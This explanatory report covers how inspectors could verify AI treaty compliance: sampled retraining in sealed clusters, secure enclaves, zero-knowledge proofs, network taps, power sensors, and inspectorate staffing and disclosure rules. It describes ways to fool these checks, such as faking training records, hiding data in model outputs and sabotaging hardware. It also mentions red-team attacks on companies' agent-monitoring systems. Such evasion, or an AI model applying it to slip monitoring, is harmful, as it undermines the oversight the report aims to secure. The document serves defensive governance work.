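Suppose a treaty bans certain kinds of training data, and a developer declares that its new model complies. Inspectors want to know whether the declared training run produced the model.

1. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals. The work between two copies is one segment. The developer keeps the data, code and settings for every segment.
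2. The developer computes a fingerprint of each record, typically 32 bytes long, and sends the fingerprints to the inspectorate. Changing a single weight would produce a completely different fingerprint, so the developer can no longer alter its records unnoticed. This is a cryptographic commitment.
3. Only now do the inspectors pick segments at random. If the developer had known the choice in advance, it could have kept just those segments honest.
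4. The developer loads the chosen records into a sealed cluster, a group of computers with no outside connection. The cluster computes the fingerprints again to confirm that these are the committed files.
5. The cluster repeats the training in each segment and compares the result with the next saved copy of the weights.
6. The inspectors receive one word, pass or fail. Staff from both sides then wipe the cluster's memory.

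The fingerprint of a huge file reveals almost nothing about its contents. A short record is riskier, because someone could guess what it says, fingerprint the guess and compare. Adding a long random number to the record before fingerprinting it prevents this.

The inspectorate has to trust the sealed cluster's answer, and the developer has to trust that its secrets won't leak. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest that the inspectorate supply, guard and operate the computers, while the developer controls the room around them and everything that leaves it. The developer's guards would check people for storage devices on their way out, and a metal enclosure could block radio signals.

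Even an honest developer's results may not match exactly, because chips can round numbers differently from one run to the next. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a similar scheme, for customers of commercial AI services, that accepts results within a small tolerance. Honest developers would fail the check if the tolerance were very strict, and small falsifications could pass if it were loose.

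A developer might also invent records of a training run that never took place. Baker and colleagues would make this harder by requiring training to start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a random order, so that the developer could not choose either to fit a fake record. Researchers have tested these defences only in limited experiments. Passing the check would not rule out a second, undeclared run, so inspectors would still have to account for the developer's other chip-hours.

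### How many segments to check

Let *f* be the fraction of segments that are false. One random check misses the fraud with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* independent checks all miss it with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*. The chance of finding at least one false segment is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance (1 − 0.99^300) of finding at least one.

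The formula does not include the total number of segments. In a run of 10,000 segments, 300 checks repeat 3 per cent of the work. If the developer divides the same run into 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3 per cent of the work and are just as likely to catch fraud in 1 per cent of the segments. But the developer then needs more storage, since 100,000 copies of a one-terabyte model fill 100 petabytes.

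Small frauds are much harder to catch. If one segment in a thousand is false, 300 checks have only a 26 per cent chance of finding one. Raising the chance to 96 per cent takes 3,200 checks (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*). If only one segment in 10,000 is false, 300 checks will probably miss it. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend adding tests that take little computing power and can be run on every segment, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights.

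The formula also assumes that the choice is truly random. To avoid having to trust each other's random numbers, the two sides can each commit to a number, reveal both, and combine them with a simple calculation to get the final choice. Neither can steer the result, because neither knew the other's number when it committed. Cankaya and colleagues use this method in their design.

### Why the size of the answer matters

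A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up about one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A connection that carries one gigabit per second could move it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. Ten thousand test results of 100 bytes each take up one megabyte, a millionth of the model's size. If no more than a megabyte could leave after each inspection, stealing the whole model would take a million inspections.

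This limit protects the weights even if the inspectors are dishonest or somebody has tampered with the software. It offers little protection for small secrets, because a megabyte is more than enough for a training method or a list of employees, and an encryption key may need only 32 bytes. So the parties must also agree on what each result will contain. Baker and colleagues suggest that the developer check the content of whatever leaves, as well as the amount.

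Inspectors could also learn a secret gradually by asking many narrow questions. Ten thousand pass-or-fail answers take up only 1,250 bytes, but if inspectors may choose each question after seeing the previous answer, they can narrow down a number the developer wants to hide. Setting the questions in advance prevents this.

Data can also leave a data centre in the model's ordinary answers to customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimated that even if inspectors rechecked those answers, a centre with 200,000 busy chips could leak about 40 megabits of hidden information per second, enough to move a one-terabyte model in under three days. This worst case assumes that the attacker controls every answer. The best remedy is to make the model's calculations exactly repeatable, because any hidden message would then show up as a difference when inspectors recheck the answers.

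### How inspectors can check a warhead without seeing it

Arms controllers have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country that promises to dismantle nuclear warheads has to show inspectors that the objects it presents are real warheads, but the radiation from a warhead gives away details of its design. An information barrier is meant to solve this. A detector in a closed box measures the radiation, and a simple computer compares the measurement with agreed values, such as a minimum amount of plutonium. The inspectors see only a green or red light that shows the result.

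The host country worries that the box secretly stores or transmits the measurement, while the inspectors worry that the host has rigged the light to turn green. Both want to take the box apart, but once the box has measured a real warhead, the host will not let the inspectors take it away because it may still contain the secret measurement.

The United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002 but never put it into service. Britain and Norway later jointly developed an information barrier. Researchers at Princeton University built one around a 1970s processor, which has only a few thousand transistors and dates from long before anyone could have planned to sabotage it for this use.

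Cankaya concludes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that nuclear researchers have tried for three decades to produce electronics that rivals can both trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips. A modern AI chip has tens of billions of transistors. The sealed cluster is an information barrier on a much larger scale, so it has the same problem.

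### Secure hardware

Some processors can create a secure enclave, a protected area that even the computer's owner cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. The developer and the inspectors both check this signature before they send in any data, so they know which program will handle it. The enclave encrypts its memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when it shuts down.

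In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tested this with real secrets on both sides. They put Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into an enclave on a single NVIDIA H100 chip, together with confidential test questions on subjects such as weapons and cyberattacks. This was meant to hide the questions from Google and the model's weights from the testers at AVERI, a research institute. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions.

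The enclave added less than 5 per cent to the computing cost. Legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle. AVERI's staff received the model's answers to judge, so the test protected the weights but released much more than a pass-or-fail result.

An earlier demonstration had involved the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software. According to Trask and colleagues, it used five rows of test data and GPT-2, an old public model. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, cited it as evidence that privacy-preserving verification was already possible, but Trask and colleagues' own pilot is much better evidence. The pilot's model still fitted on one chip, though, and the largest models would need enclaves that span many linked chips, which the team has yet to build.

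Their pilot also required more trust than rival states could be expected to show. Google owned the model, ran the cloud service and verified the enclave's signature. AVERI knowingly accepted that some of Google's code was closed to inspection. *AViD Workshop 2026* points out that the outside party also has to trust the company that made the chip. For China, that would usually be an American company.

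The chips may also have unintended flaws. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's secure hardware. Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing AI chips could withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Engineers often cannot repair a flaw in the hardware itself, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

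### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer convince an inspector that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the secret numbers that went into it. The developer first commits to the model's weights, and the inspector then sends the test questions. The developer runs the test and returns the score with a proof that the committed weights produced it. The proof turns the model's calculation into a large set of equations, which the inspector tests at random points, and a false score would almost certainly fail. The inspector doesn't have to trust the developer's chips, and the two sides don't need a sealed room.

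The difficulty is that the proofs require a lot of computing. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that for a text of 512 tokens, roughly a page, producing the proof on one NVIDIA A100 chip would take 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. The inspector could check the proof in under half a second. These estimates are sums of separate timings of the main operations on artificial numbers, not timings of a complete audit.

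Committing to the weights took another 124 to 142 seconds per billion weights. At that rate, a model with a trillion weights would need about a day and a half, but the developer would only have to do this once. The proofs are a bigger burden because every new text needs one. Proofs for ten thousand pages would take about 15 days at the speed for the 13-billion-weight model, although many chips could share the work. The inspector also has to know the model's architecture, which some companies keep secret.

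A proof about a test score does not show how the developer trained the model. Proving the training takes far more computation because every step adds to the calculation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step for a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take nearly two days. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove a large language model's full training with current techniques.

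*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) contrasts zero-knowledge proofs with sampled recomputation, which takes little compute but gives only statistical assurance. That suggests reserving the proofs for short, very important questions.

The proofs and the fingerprints both depend on sound cryptography. Given the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in December 2026, an inspectorate would be wise to plan how it would replace its cryptographic methods. For example, developers could fingerprint their old records again with a newer function before anyone learned to forge the old fingerprints.

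### Network taps and power sensors

The checks so far test what a developer has declared. To find undeclared work, inspectors could monitor the data centre from outside its chips.

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device for the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world. It would fingerprint the data passing through and send inspectors only the fingerprints. Inspectors could later pick some fingerprints at random, and the developer would have to bring the matching data to a sealed facility and show that declared work had produced it. A glass splitter on the inspectors' cable would give the developer an identical copy of the signal, so the developer could confirm that only fingerprints had left.

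Nobody has yet built a working device from their design. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, whereas a data centre link may carry 100 gigabits per second. Other engineers have built comparable traffic filters that run at that speed. The device could not detect data that leaves by another route, such as a hidden radio, so somebody would also have to guard and search the building.

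A chip's power use can also provide evidence of what work it is doing. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports 23.4 hours of electric current recordings from a probe clamped to the power supply of one NVIDIA H200 chip. A program was trained on the current during declared work and raised an alarm when the current departed from that pattern. It detected all 188 periods of hidden training in one day's recordings, usually within about three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

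This is a good result for one chip running a very small model of 168 million weights. But at the same rate, a data centre with 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could not investigate them all, so they would have to look for large groups of chips that triggered alarms at the same time. Kimpson also did not test the detector against an operator who had studied it and adapted to it.

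The method needs an accurate recording of the declared work for comparison. If the operator corrupted the recording, the monitor could miss hidden training without showing a fault. Inspectors should therefore supervise the recording. They can also run known training later to test whether it triggers the alarm, though Kimpson found that this would not expose every corrupted recording.

Power readings show when a company is training a model, even though they do not contain the model's weights. Detailed measurements of a chip's power use have also helped attackers work out encryption keys. It would be safer to analyse the readings inside the data centre and release only the alarms.

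### What is ready to use

| Method | What a pass shows | What inspectors learn | Main costs | Ready for large models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled recomputation in a sealed cluster | The checked parts of the declared run are probably genuine | Pass or fail | Repeating part of the run; storing records; guarding the cluster | No, rivals would first have to build a cluster they both trust |
| Information barrier | An object has an agreed property | A green or red light | Years of joint design and vetting | Only as a principle |
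| Secure hardware | An approved program tested a particular model | A score, or the model's answers if the developer agrees | Under 5 per cent more computing; legal work and code review | Tested on one chip, and only for parties that trust its maker |
| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights produced the score | The score and the architecture | About two minutes per page of text for 13 billion weights | No |
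| Network taps | Declared work explains the sampled traffic | Fingerprints and their timing | Installing the devices; storing the traffic | Designed but not built |
| Power sensors | Power use resembles the declared work | Alarms | Up to one sensor per chip; investigating false alarms | Tested on one chip with a small model |

In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the approaches they studied needed years of research. They called trusted computing infrastructure for rerunning a rival's work "a tall order". One of their more promising options was to slow the connections between groups of chips, so that the groups could still handle customers' requests but could not efficiently train a large model together. They thought this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

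Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They thought whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation, but that a determined state could probably get around the technical checks until researchers solved several problems, including how to prove from tapped traffic that a cluster had run only the declared work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, was more optimistic, estimating that states could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. That effort would include building special hardware and a data centre that both sides had verified.

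The 2026 tests are real progress, especially Google's decision to put a proprietary model into an enclave with someone else's secret questions. But nobody in these tests was trying to steal secrets for a government, and neither test used a model of the largest size. Proofs of how a developer trained a model are less developed, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still classes them as needing research and development. One reply in an online discussion of *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* suggests checking how companies run their models and auditing finished models until checks on training are ready.

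Until then, Scher and Thiergart would give inspectors more access to make up for the missing technology. The physical inspections they describe could start almost immediately. This is uncomfortable for a developer worried about leaks, because the methods that are ready soonest also reveal the most to inspectors.

### Who builds, installs and maintains the equipment?

American technicians reportedly hid antennas in UNSCOM's camera system, so an AI inspectorate would have to worry about similar devices hidden in its taps, its sensors, and the cameras monitoring its sealed clusters.

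Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, published design for the devices, and perhaps develop it together. The developer's representatives would watch the devices being made and assembled, scan the finished ones and take a random sample apart. The inspectorate would also vet the devices and seal them so that tampering left a mark.

Random selection works best if the developer chooses which devices to install and which to dismantle from a finished batch, because the manufacturer then cannot prepare clean examples for inspection. If 1 per cent of the devices in a large batch have hidden functions, the earlier formula gives a probability of about 95 per cent that dismantling 300 devices will reveal at least one with hidden functions.

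But a spy may need only one compromised device to steal everything. If one device out of 10,000 contains a transmitter, dismantling 300 has a 3 per cent chance of finding it. Random selection is better at protecting inspectors from cheating than at protecting developers from espionage, because a developer hiding a large training run usually has to falsify many records or rig many sensors. The developer therefore also has to stop secrets from leaving a compromised device, by blocking radio signals and checking a copy of everything the device sends.

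Taking a device apart does not always reveal sabotage, either. Cankaya describes an experiment in which researchers altered a chip by changing the chemical treatment of its silicon, without adding parts or touching the layout. Even an electron microscope would be very unlikely to reveal the change.

Cankaya proposes that each side bring its own computer to the sealed room, so that rivals don't have to trust the same chip. Both computers receive the same records, and a result leaves only if they agree. The inspectorate's machine cannot send out anything extra, and the developer's machine cannot produce a false pass, because in either case the two outputs would differ. The only parts both sides would have to trust are simple ones, such as glass splitters, which they can examine under a microscope. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on this idea, explains that each side feels safe enough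 relying on its own domestic chips.

This seems the most promising answer to UNSCOM's camera problem, but it is still a working draft. The two computers might produce different results because of a fault, fraud or a rounding error, and the parties would need a procedure for finding out which. Each deliberate failure of a machine could also leak one bit of information, so Cankaya would limit the number of failures. Countries that cannot make their own chips would have to borrow them from an ally, much as UNSCOM borrowed its cameras.

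Maintenance needs its own rules. A computer that has handled a company's weights cannot go back to the inspectorate for repair. Staff would have to destroy it on site, with both sides watching, and replace it from the same randomly selected stock. A software update can change what a device does as much as a new part can, so it would need the same approval as the original program.

The devices also have to be inspected after installation, because examining a sample, as Iran did with an IAEA camera, does not rule out problems in the devices already in use. Both sides should therefore be able to pick a working device at random, without warning, and open it together inside the data centre.

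## Staffing, intelligence and disclosure rules for an AI inspectorate

The equipment that would let inspectors check an AI model without seeing its secrets is not ready for the largest models. Until it is, inspectors will have to see some of those secrets. An inspectorate's rules will determine who the inspectors are, who can remove them, where their leads come from and what they may report. AI companies have recently begun to settle similar questions for themselves by letting outside researchers work in their offices.

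### What AI companies show outsiders now

Until recently, outsiders often tested only a company's finished AI model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late. A dangerous model can do harm inside the company long before then, and many risks depend on the company's procedures as much as on the model.

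Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart test models under voluntary agreements. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced in August 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic would give it access to major new models before and after release. It did not say in the announcement who would decide what it could publish. Both institutes are government bodies, so a Chinese official would have little reason to consider them neutral.

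METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has seen more of the companies' internal work. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning. From August to October, METR also had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to roughly 2.5 full-time staff, to study how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free.

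Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment and workspace and can use internal tools.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised outsiders "employee level" access. On 16 November the company announced its programme in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, also says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Under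 the terms published there, OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member and decides whether to grant any further access.

| Arrangement | What outsiders can see | What the company can keep out of print | What outsiders may publish about the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's study of Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | Internal data, interviews, a private version of a risk report | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether METR's findings depended on it |
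| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors use | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture; no veto | Whether METR thinks a redaction was justified |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Confidential information; what employees said, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | How redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |
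| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts | Non-public information; all results on internal-only models | What it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and the effect |

Transluce will give its full findings, including material withheld from the public, to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also take disputes to that committee.

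More outsiders should soon be evaluating AI companies. According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. If the companies do the hiring, they will probably have a lot of influence over what the auditors can publish.

### Why this access is a limited guide

The current arrangements show that outsiders can work with a developer's secrets and still publish criticism, but not that a developer would accept inspectors who report to foreign governments.

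A British parliamentary committee recently tested the limits of this openness. On 27 November its chair, Liam Byrne, asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's study. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf on 4 December, saying the missing information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard for others to verify. The same day, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December.

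Anthropic was dealing here with a friendly country whose government institute already works on the safety of Anthropic's models. An international inspectorate would request similar evidence on behalf of governments including China's, which would increase Anthropic's fear of helping its competitors.

A company can also end the access it has granted. Anthropic compared its arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks, but a bank cannot remove its examiners. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also doubts METR's independence, quoting METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Those ties probably help METR win the companies' trust, but they would make METR unacceptable to a foreign rival.

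Attackers have also targeted AI evaluators. According to METR (2026), attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March 2026. In May, others tried to reach its internal data through an entry point it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. An inspectorate that held secrets from several countries would have to expect attacks by those countries' intelligence services.

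### Who should employ the inspectors

Companies and governments could quickly lend an inspectorate skilled people at little cost. Borrowed engineers would know how developers train models today, which matters because methods change within months. But as UNSCOM discovered, the lender also controls an expert's salary and next posting. An American company's engineer who inspected a Chinese rival could bring home secrets useful to the company and the American government.

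Employing inspectors directly, as the Amorim panel recommended for Iraq, weakens that tie but costs more. Two hundred inspectors at $500,000 each would cost $100 million a year, about the price of 3,300 H100 chips at $30,000 each. That is a lot for an international organisation but little for the AI industry. METR has raised money on a similar scale, reporting commitments of around $71 million in six months. But an inspectorate should not depend on donors, because a large donor could threaten to leave whenever it disliked a finding. Fixed contributions from every member state would give an AI inspectorate the long-term, independent funding that the Amorim panel wanted for UNSCOM's successor.

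Even the inspectorate's own employees would often find their next job at a company they had inspected. Anthropic's policy is that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols cover conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Developers can tempt assessors with large sums. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for over $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, and nobody has shown that the approach affected its work. An inspectorate could reduce the risk that outside offers influence its staff by banning them from negotiating with developers. It could also pay them for a year after they leave, during which they could not join a developer or an intelligence service. A longer ban would protect secrets better, but good engineers would be less willing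 to apply.

Permanent inspectors would gradually lose touch with current methods, so the inspectorate would still need outside specialists for some visits. Permanent staff could take the notes and write the report, while the specialists answered specific technical questions. Specialists could still remember good ideas they saw, so the inspectorate should not send them into a competitor's laboratory unless nobody else can do the job.

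### May a state refuse an inspector?

A state that suspects an inspector of spying may be unable to explain its suspicion without exposing its own sources. The IAEA therefore lets states reject inspectors without giving a reason, as Iran did with experienced Europeans.

At the other extreme, an inspectorate could send whomever it liked. Its inspectors would be hard to intimidate, but powerful states would probably refuse to join. AI companies also expect a say in who inspects them. OpenAI, for example, can screen Transluce's staff for problems with security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

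A limited right to refuse inspectors would be a reasonable compromise. The inspectorate could give each state a list of its inspectors every year and let the state strike out one in five without explanation. Any further refusal would need reasons, which the state could give in confidence to a small panel. The limit should apply separately to each speciality. Otherwise a state offered 50 inspectors could use its ten refusals to remove the only six who understood training code.

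The state should make its choices before it knows who will inspect which site. Excluding all nationals of a rival would be simpler, but in a US-China agreement it would rule out many of the best-qualified people. Mixed teams could include them, with a colleague from a third country present whenever they examined sensitive material.

### Intelligence with limited feedback

An inspectorate that refused intelligence would be harder to manipulate, but it would mostly see what states had declared. It would probably miss a data centre built under a false company name, for example, unless someone told it where to look.

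Governments could also abuse tips. An intelligence service that wanted a closer look at a rival's new model could claim the rival had trained it illegally. The inspectorate should therefore let a tip influence where inspectors go and what question they ask, but never what they may take away. If the agreement allows only a sealed check of the weights, even an alarming tip should lead only to a sealed check.

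UNMOVIC's rule that intelligence should pass only to the inspectors, never back, was too strict, at least as written, because feedback helps providers improve their next tip. An AI inspectorate could answer the provider of a tip with "confirmed", "not confirmed" or "could not determine", provided the inspected state received the same words at the same time. Inspectors should not discuss the visit privately with the provider.

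As with UNMOVIC, the provider would still learn something from seeing inspectors arrive at the site it had named, and random visits would not hide this well. If the inspectorate visited ten of its 100 sites at random each month, any given site would have only a one in ten chance of being chosen that month. A provider that saw inspectors at the site a week after its tip could reasonably conclude that they had come because of the tip.

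### Who buys and services the equipment

METR's staff at Anthropic use company laptops, and OpenAI supplies the devices and infrastructure for Transluce's staff. This is sensible for invited evaluators because the company can watch for data leaks. But a developer that wanted to cheat could use its control of the devices to read inspectors' notes, learn what they suspected and alter the files they saw.

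Governments could donate equipment instead. This would be cheap and might give inspectors the best technology available, but few states would trust the equipment after the reports of antennas in UNSCOM's cameras. Donating money is safer because the inspectorate can then choose its own supplier.

The inspectorate should own its instruments, buy them from several suppliers and service them with its own staff. The developer should control the building that houses them. Inspectors could keep their notes on an inspectorate computer that never leaves the developer's premises. The inspectorate would hold the decryption key, and the developer would control physical access to the computer. Neither side could simply take the computer away, though either could still try to break into it.

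### What reports should tell member states

Full reports would let every member judge the evidence for itself. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for such openness because research on how humans might lose control of AI is still young. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so an expert's unexplained verdict is hard to evaluate.

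Anything the inspectorate sends to member governments is likely to reach their intelligence services, as the IAEA's reports on Iran probably do. Reporting only "complied" or "did not comply" would protect developers much better, but few governments would accept an accusation against themselves, or a rival's acquittal, on that basis.

An inspectorate could report its conclusion, methods, degree of confidence and any requests the developer refused. The evidence would stay on the developer's premises. If a member disputed the conclusion, a small review team could examine the evidence there, with experts acceptable to both that member and the inspected state.

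Inspectors should label every omission. METR (2026) did this in March, when it reviewed a risk report on an Anthropic model. Anthropic had made five redactions, citing intellectual property for four and public safety for one. METR noted that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. METR thought disclosing the redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk.

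That worked because little of importance was missing. METR's autumn study of Anthropic's research was a harder case, and readers had to rely much more on METR's judgement. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes METR's right to disclose whether any of its findings depended significantly on redacted information. An inspectorate should have the same right.

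OpenAI's rule on conversations with staff is less suitable for an inspectorate. Apollo Research cannot publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. An inspectorate would need to use such testimony without the company's approval, since employees may describe something the company wants to hide.

The Amorim panel also suggested a single point of contact with the press. This would make inspectors less likely to reveal something by accident, though it would not stop deliberate leaks.

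### Four ways to treat AI information

Under an agreement, the inspectorate could sort information before inspections begin, so that inspectors and developers do not have to argue over each file. It would ask whether inspectors need the information to check compliance with a rule, and whether the owner could recover from a leak.

- **Hand over** information that would do little damage if it reached every member government.
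- **Show on site only** information that a person has to examine but that would help a thief or attacker.
- **Prove without showing** secrets whose loss nobody could undo, when inspectors need only a short answer about them.
- **Withhold** anything that no rule requires.

| Information | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI chips and total computing used | Hand over | Members need these figures to judge compliance |
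| Fingerprints of weights and records | Hand over | They fix the contents without revealing them |
| Summary test results | Hand over | They rarely help anyone build a model |
| Full test transcripts | Show on site only | A rival could train on them |
| Detailed records of computing jobs | Show on site only | Inspectors must look for gaps, but rivals could predict the next model |
| Data centre layout and security | Show on site only | Inspectors need to walk round; a thief or bomber could use the plans |
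| Weak points in safeguards | Show on site only, at least until repaired | Attackers could use them immediately |
| Model weights | Prove without showing | A stolen copy is permanent |
| Training code, methods and data | Prove without showing | A rival could use the ideas in all its later models |
| Users' conversations | Withhold, or prove one narrow fact about them | Most rules do not require them, and lost privacy cannot be restored |
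| Passwords and encryption keys | Withhold | They open everything else |
| Methods for breaking widely used encryption | Withhold | A leak could harm people everywhere |

The IAEA already examines some nuclear design information only on the owner's premises. The same arrangement is particularly suitable for information about weak points in AI companies' safeguards. METR lists two three-week exercises from 2026 in which outside researchers attacked the systems that OpenAI and Anthropic use to monitor their AI agents. The researchers found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. An inspectorate would want to know that such flaws existed and that the company had fixed them, but member governments would not need instructions for exploiting them.

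A developer could sometimes prove that its model has a dangerous ability without revealing the method. Suppose a developer claimed its model could forge a type of digital signature. Inspectors could choose a random message and ask for a forged signature on it. A valid forgery would prove the claim without revealing how the attack worked, though rivals who learned that an attack exists could start looking for it.

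Chip locations could also get more protection. Scher and Thiergart describe chips that would show roughly where they are by answering signals from servers around the world. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within one millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Inspectors could check which country a chip was in without learning the building's address. But a thief who extracted the chip's secret key could answer from somewhere else, so the method needs more secure chips than developers have now.

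The proofs for weights and training are not ready for the largest models either. In the meantime, inspectors could test a model on the developer's premises, using a limited number of questions and without copying the weights. Training methods are harder to protect. Letting inspectors read the code could harm a developer more than the agreement benefits it, so the parties may have to accept weaker checks on training for a few years.

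### Does Iraq's experience apply to AI?

UNSCOM is in some ways a poor guide to AI inspections. The Security Council imposed it on Iraq, which had just lost a war, while the United States and China would have to agree to AI inspections and could withdraw. Both have vetoes in the Security Council, so the Council could not force either to readmit inspectors.

Iraq's information leaked through governments that paid UNSCOM's experts, supplied its equipment and decoded its recordings. These arrangements did not depend on Iraq's defeat, and governments could make the same ones for an inspectorate that all members had joined voluntarily. Leakage would be more dangerous there, because members could leave and a single scandal might end the agreement.

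Mutual inspection could discourage intelligence services from using inspections to spy. Iraq had no right to inspect American weapons laboratories in the 1990s, so Washington had little reason to fear retaliation in kind. Under an AI agreement, an American service that misused an inspection in China would have to worry that Chinese inspectors would do the same at American companies. That might restrain both sides, but each might also spy because it expected the other to.

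### Would strict secrecy leave inspectors without leads?

Governments may share less intelligence with an inspectorate that tells them almost nothing in return. That risk is the main reason to let an AI inspectorate tell them whether it confirmed a tip.

Secrecy would not cut off every lead, however, because it restricts what leaves the inspectorate, not what comes in. AI inspectors could also find leads without intelligence services. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory, because the supply chain is narrow. If a company bought 50,000 chips and declared only 40,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 10,000. Employees could also report violations directly to inspectors.

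The inspectorate might still miss a smuggling network if it had no help from an intelligence service. It would have to accept missing some leads to keep its access, because once states expel it, it can no longer follow up the leads it has.

### What if a state alleges spying to end inspections?

Rules cannot stop a state from making such an accusation, even dishonestly, but an inspectorate can prepare in advance a way to examine it.

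The inspectorate should keep a log of who opened each record, when and on which machine. The log could reveal what inspectors suspected, so the developer would receive only a daily fingerprint of it. If someone later alleged spying, investigators could open the log and use the fingerprints to check that nobody had changed it.

All members should choose a standing panel in advance to investigate alleged leaks. The accusing state would tell the panel in confidence what had leaked, or which person or device it suspected. The panel would then have 30 days to study the log, question staff and open equipment. During that time, the inspectorate would suspend the accused inspector or disconnect the suspect device, and other inspections would continue. The panel would then publish whether the evidence supported the charge, contradicted it or left it unresolved.

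Some charges would remain unresolved, because a log cannot record what an inspector tells an intelligence officer in private. A state could also reject the panel's findings and expel the inspectors. Other governments would still know whether the state had offered any evidence and whether it had let anyone examine that evidence.
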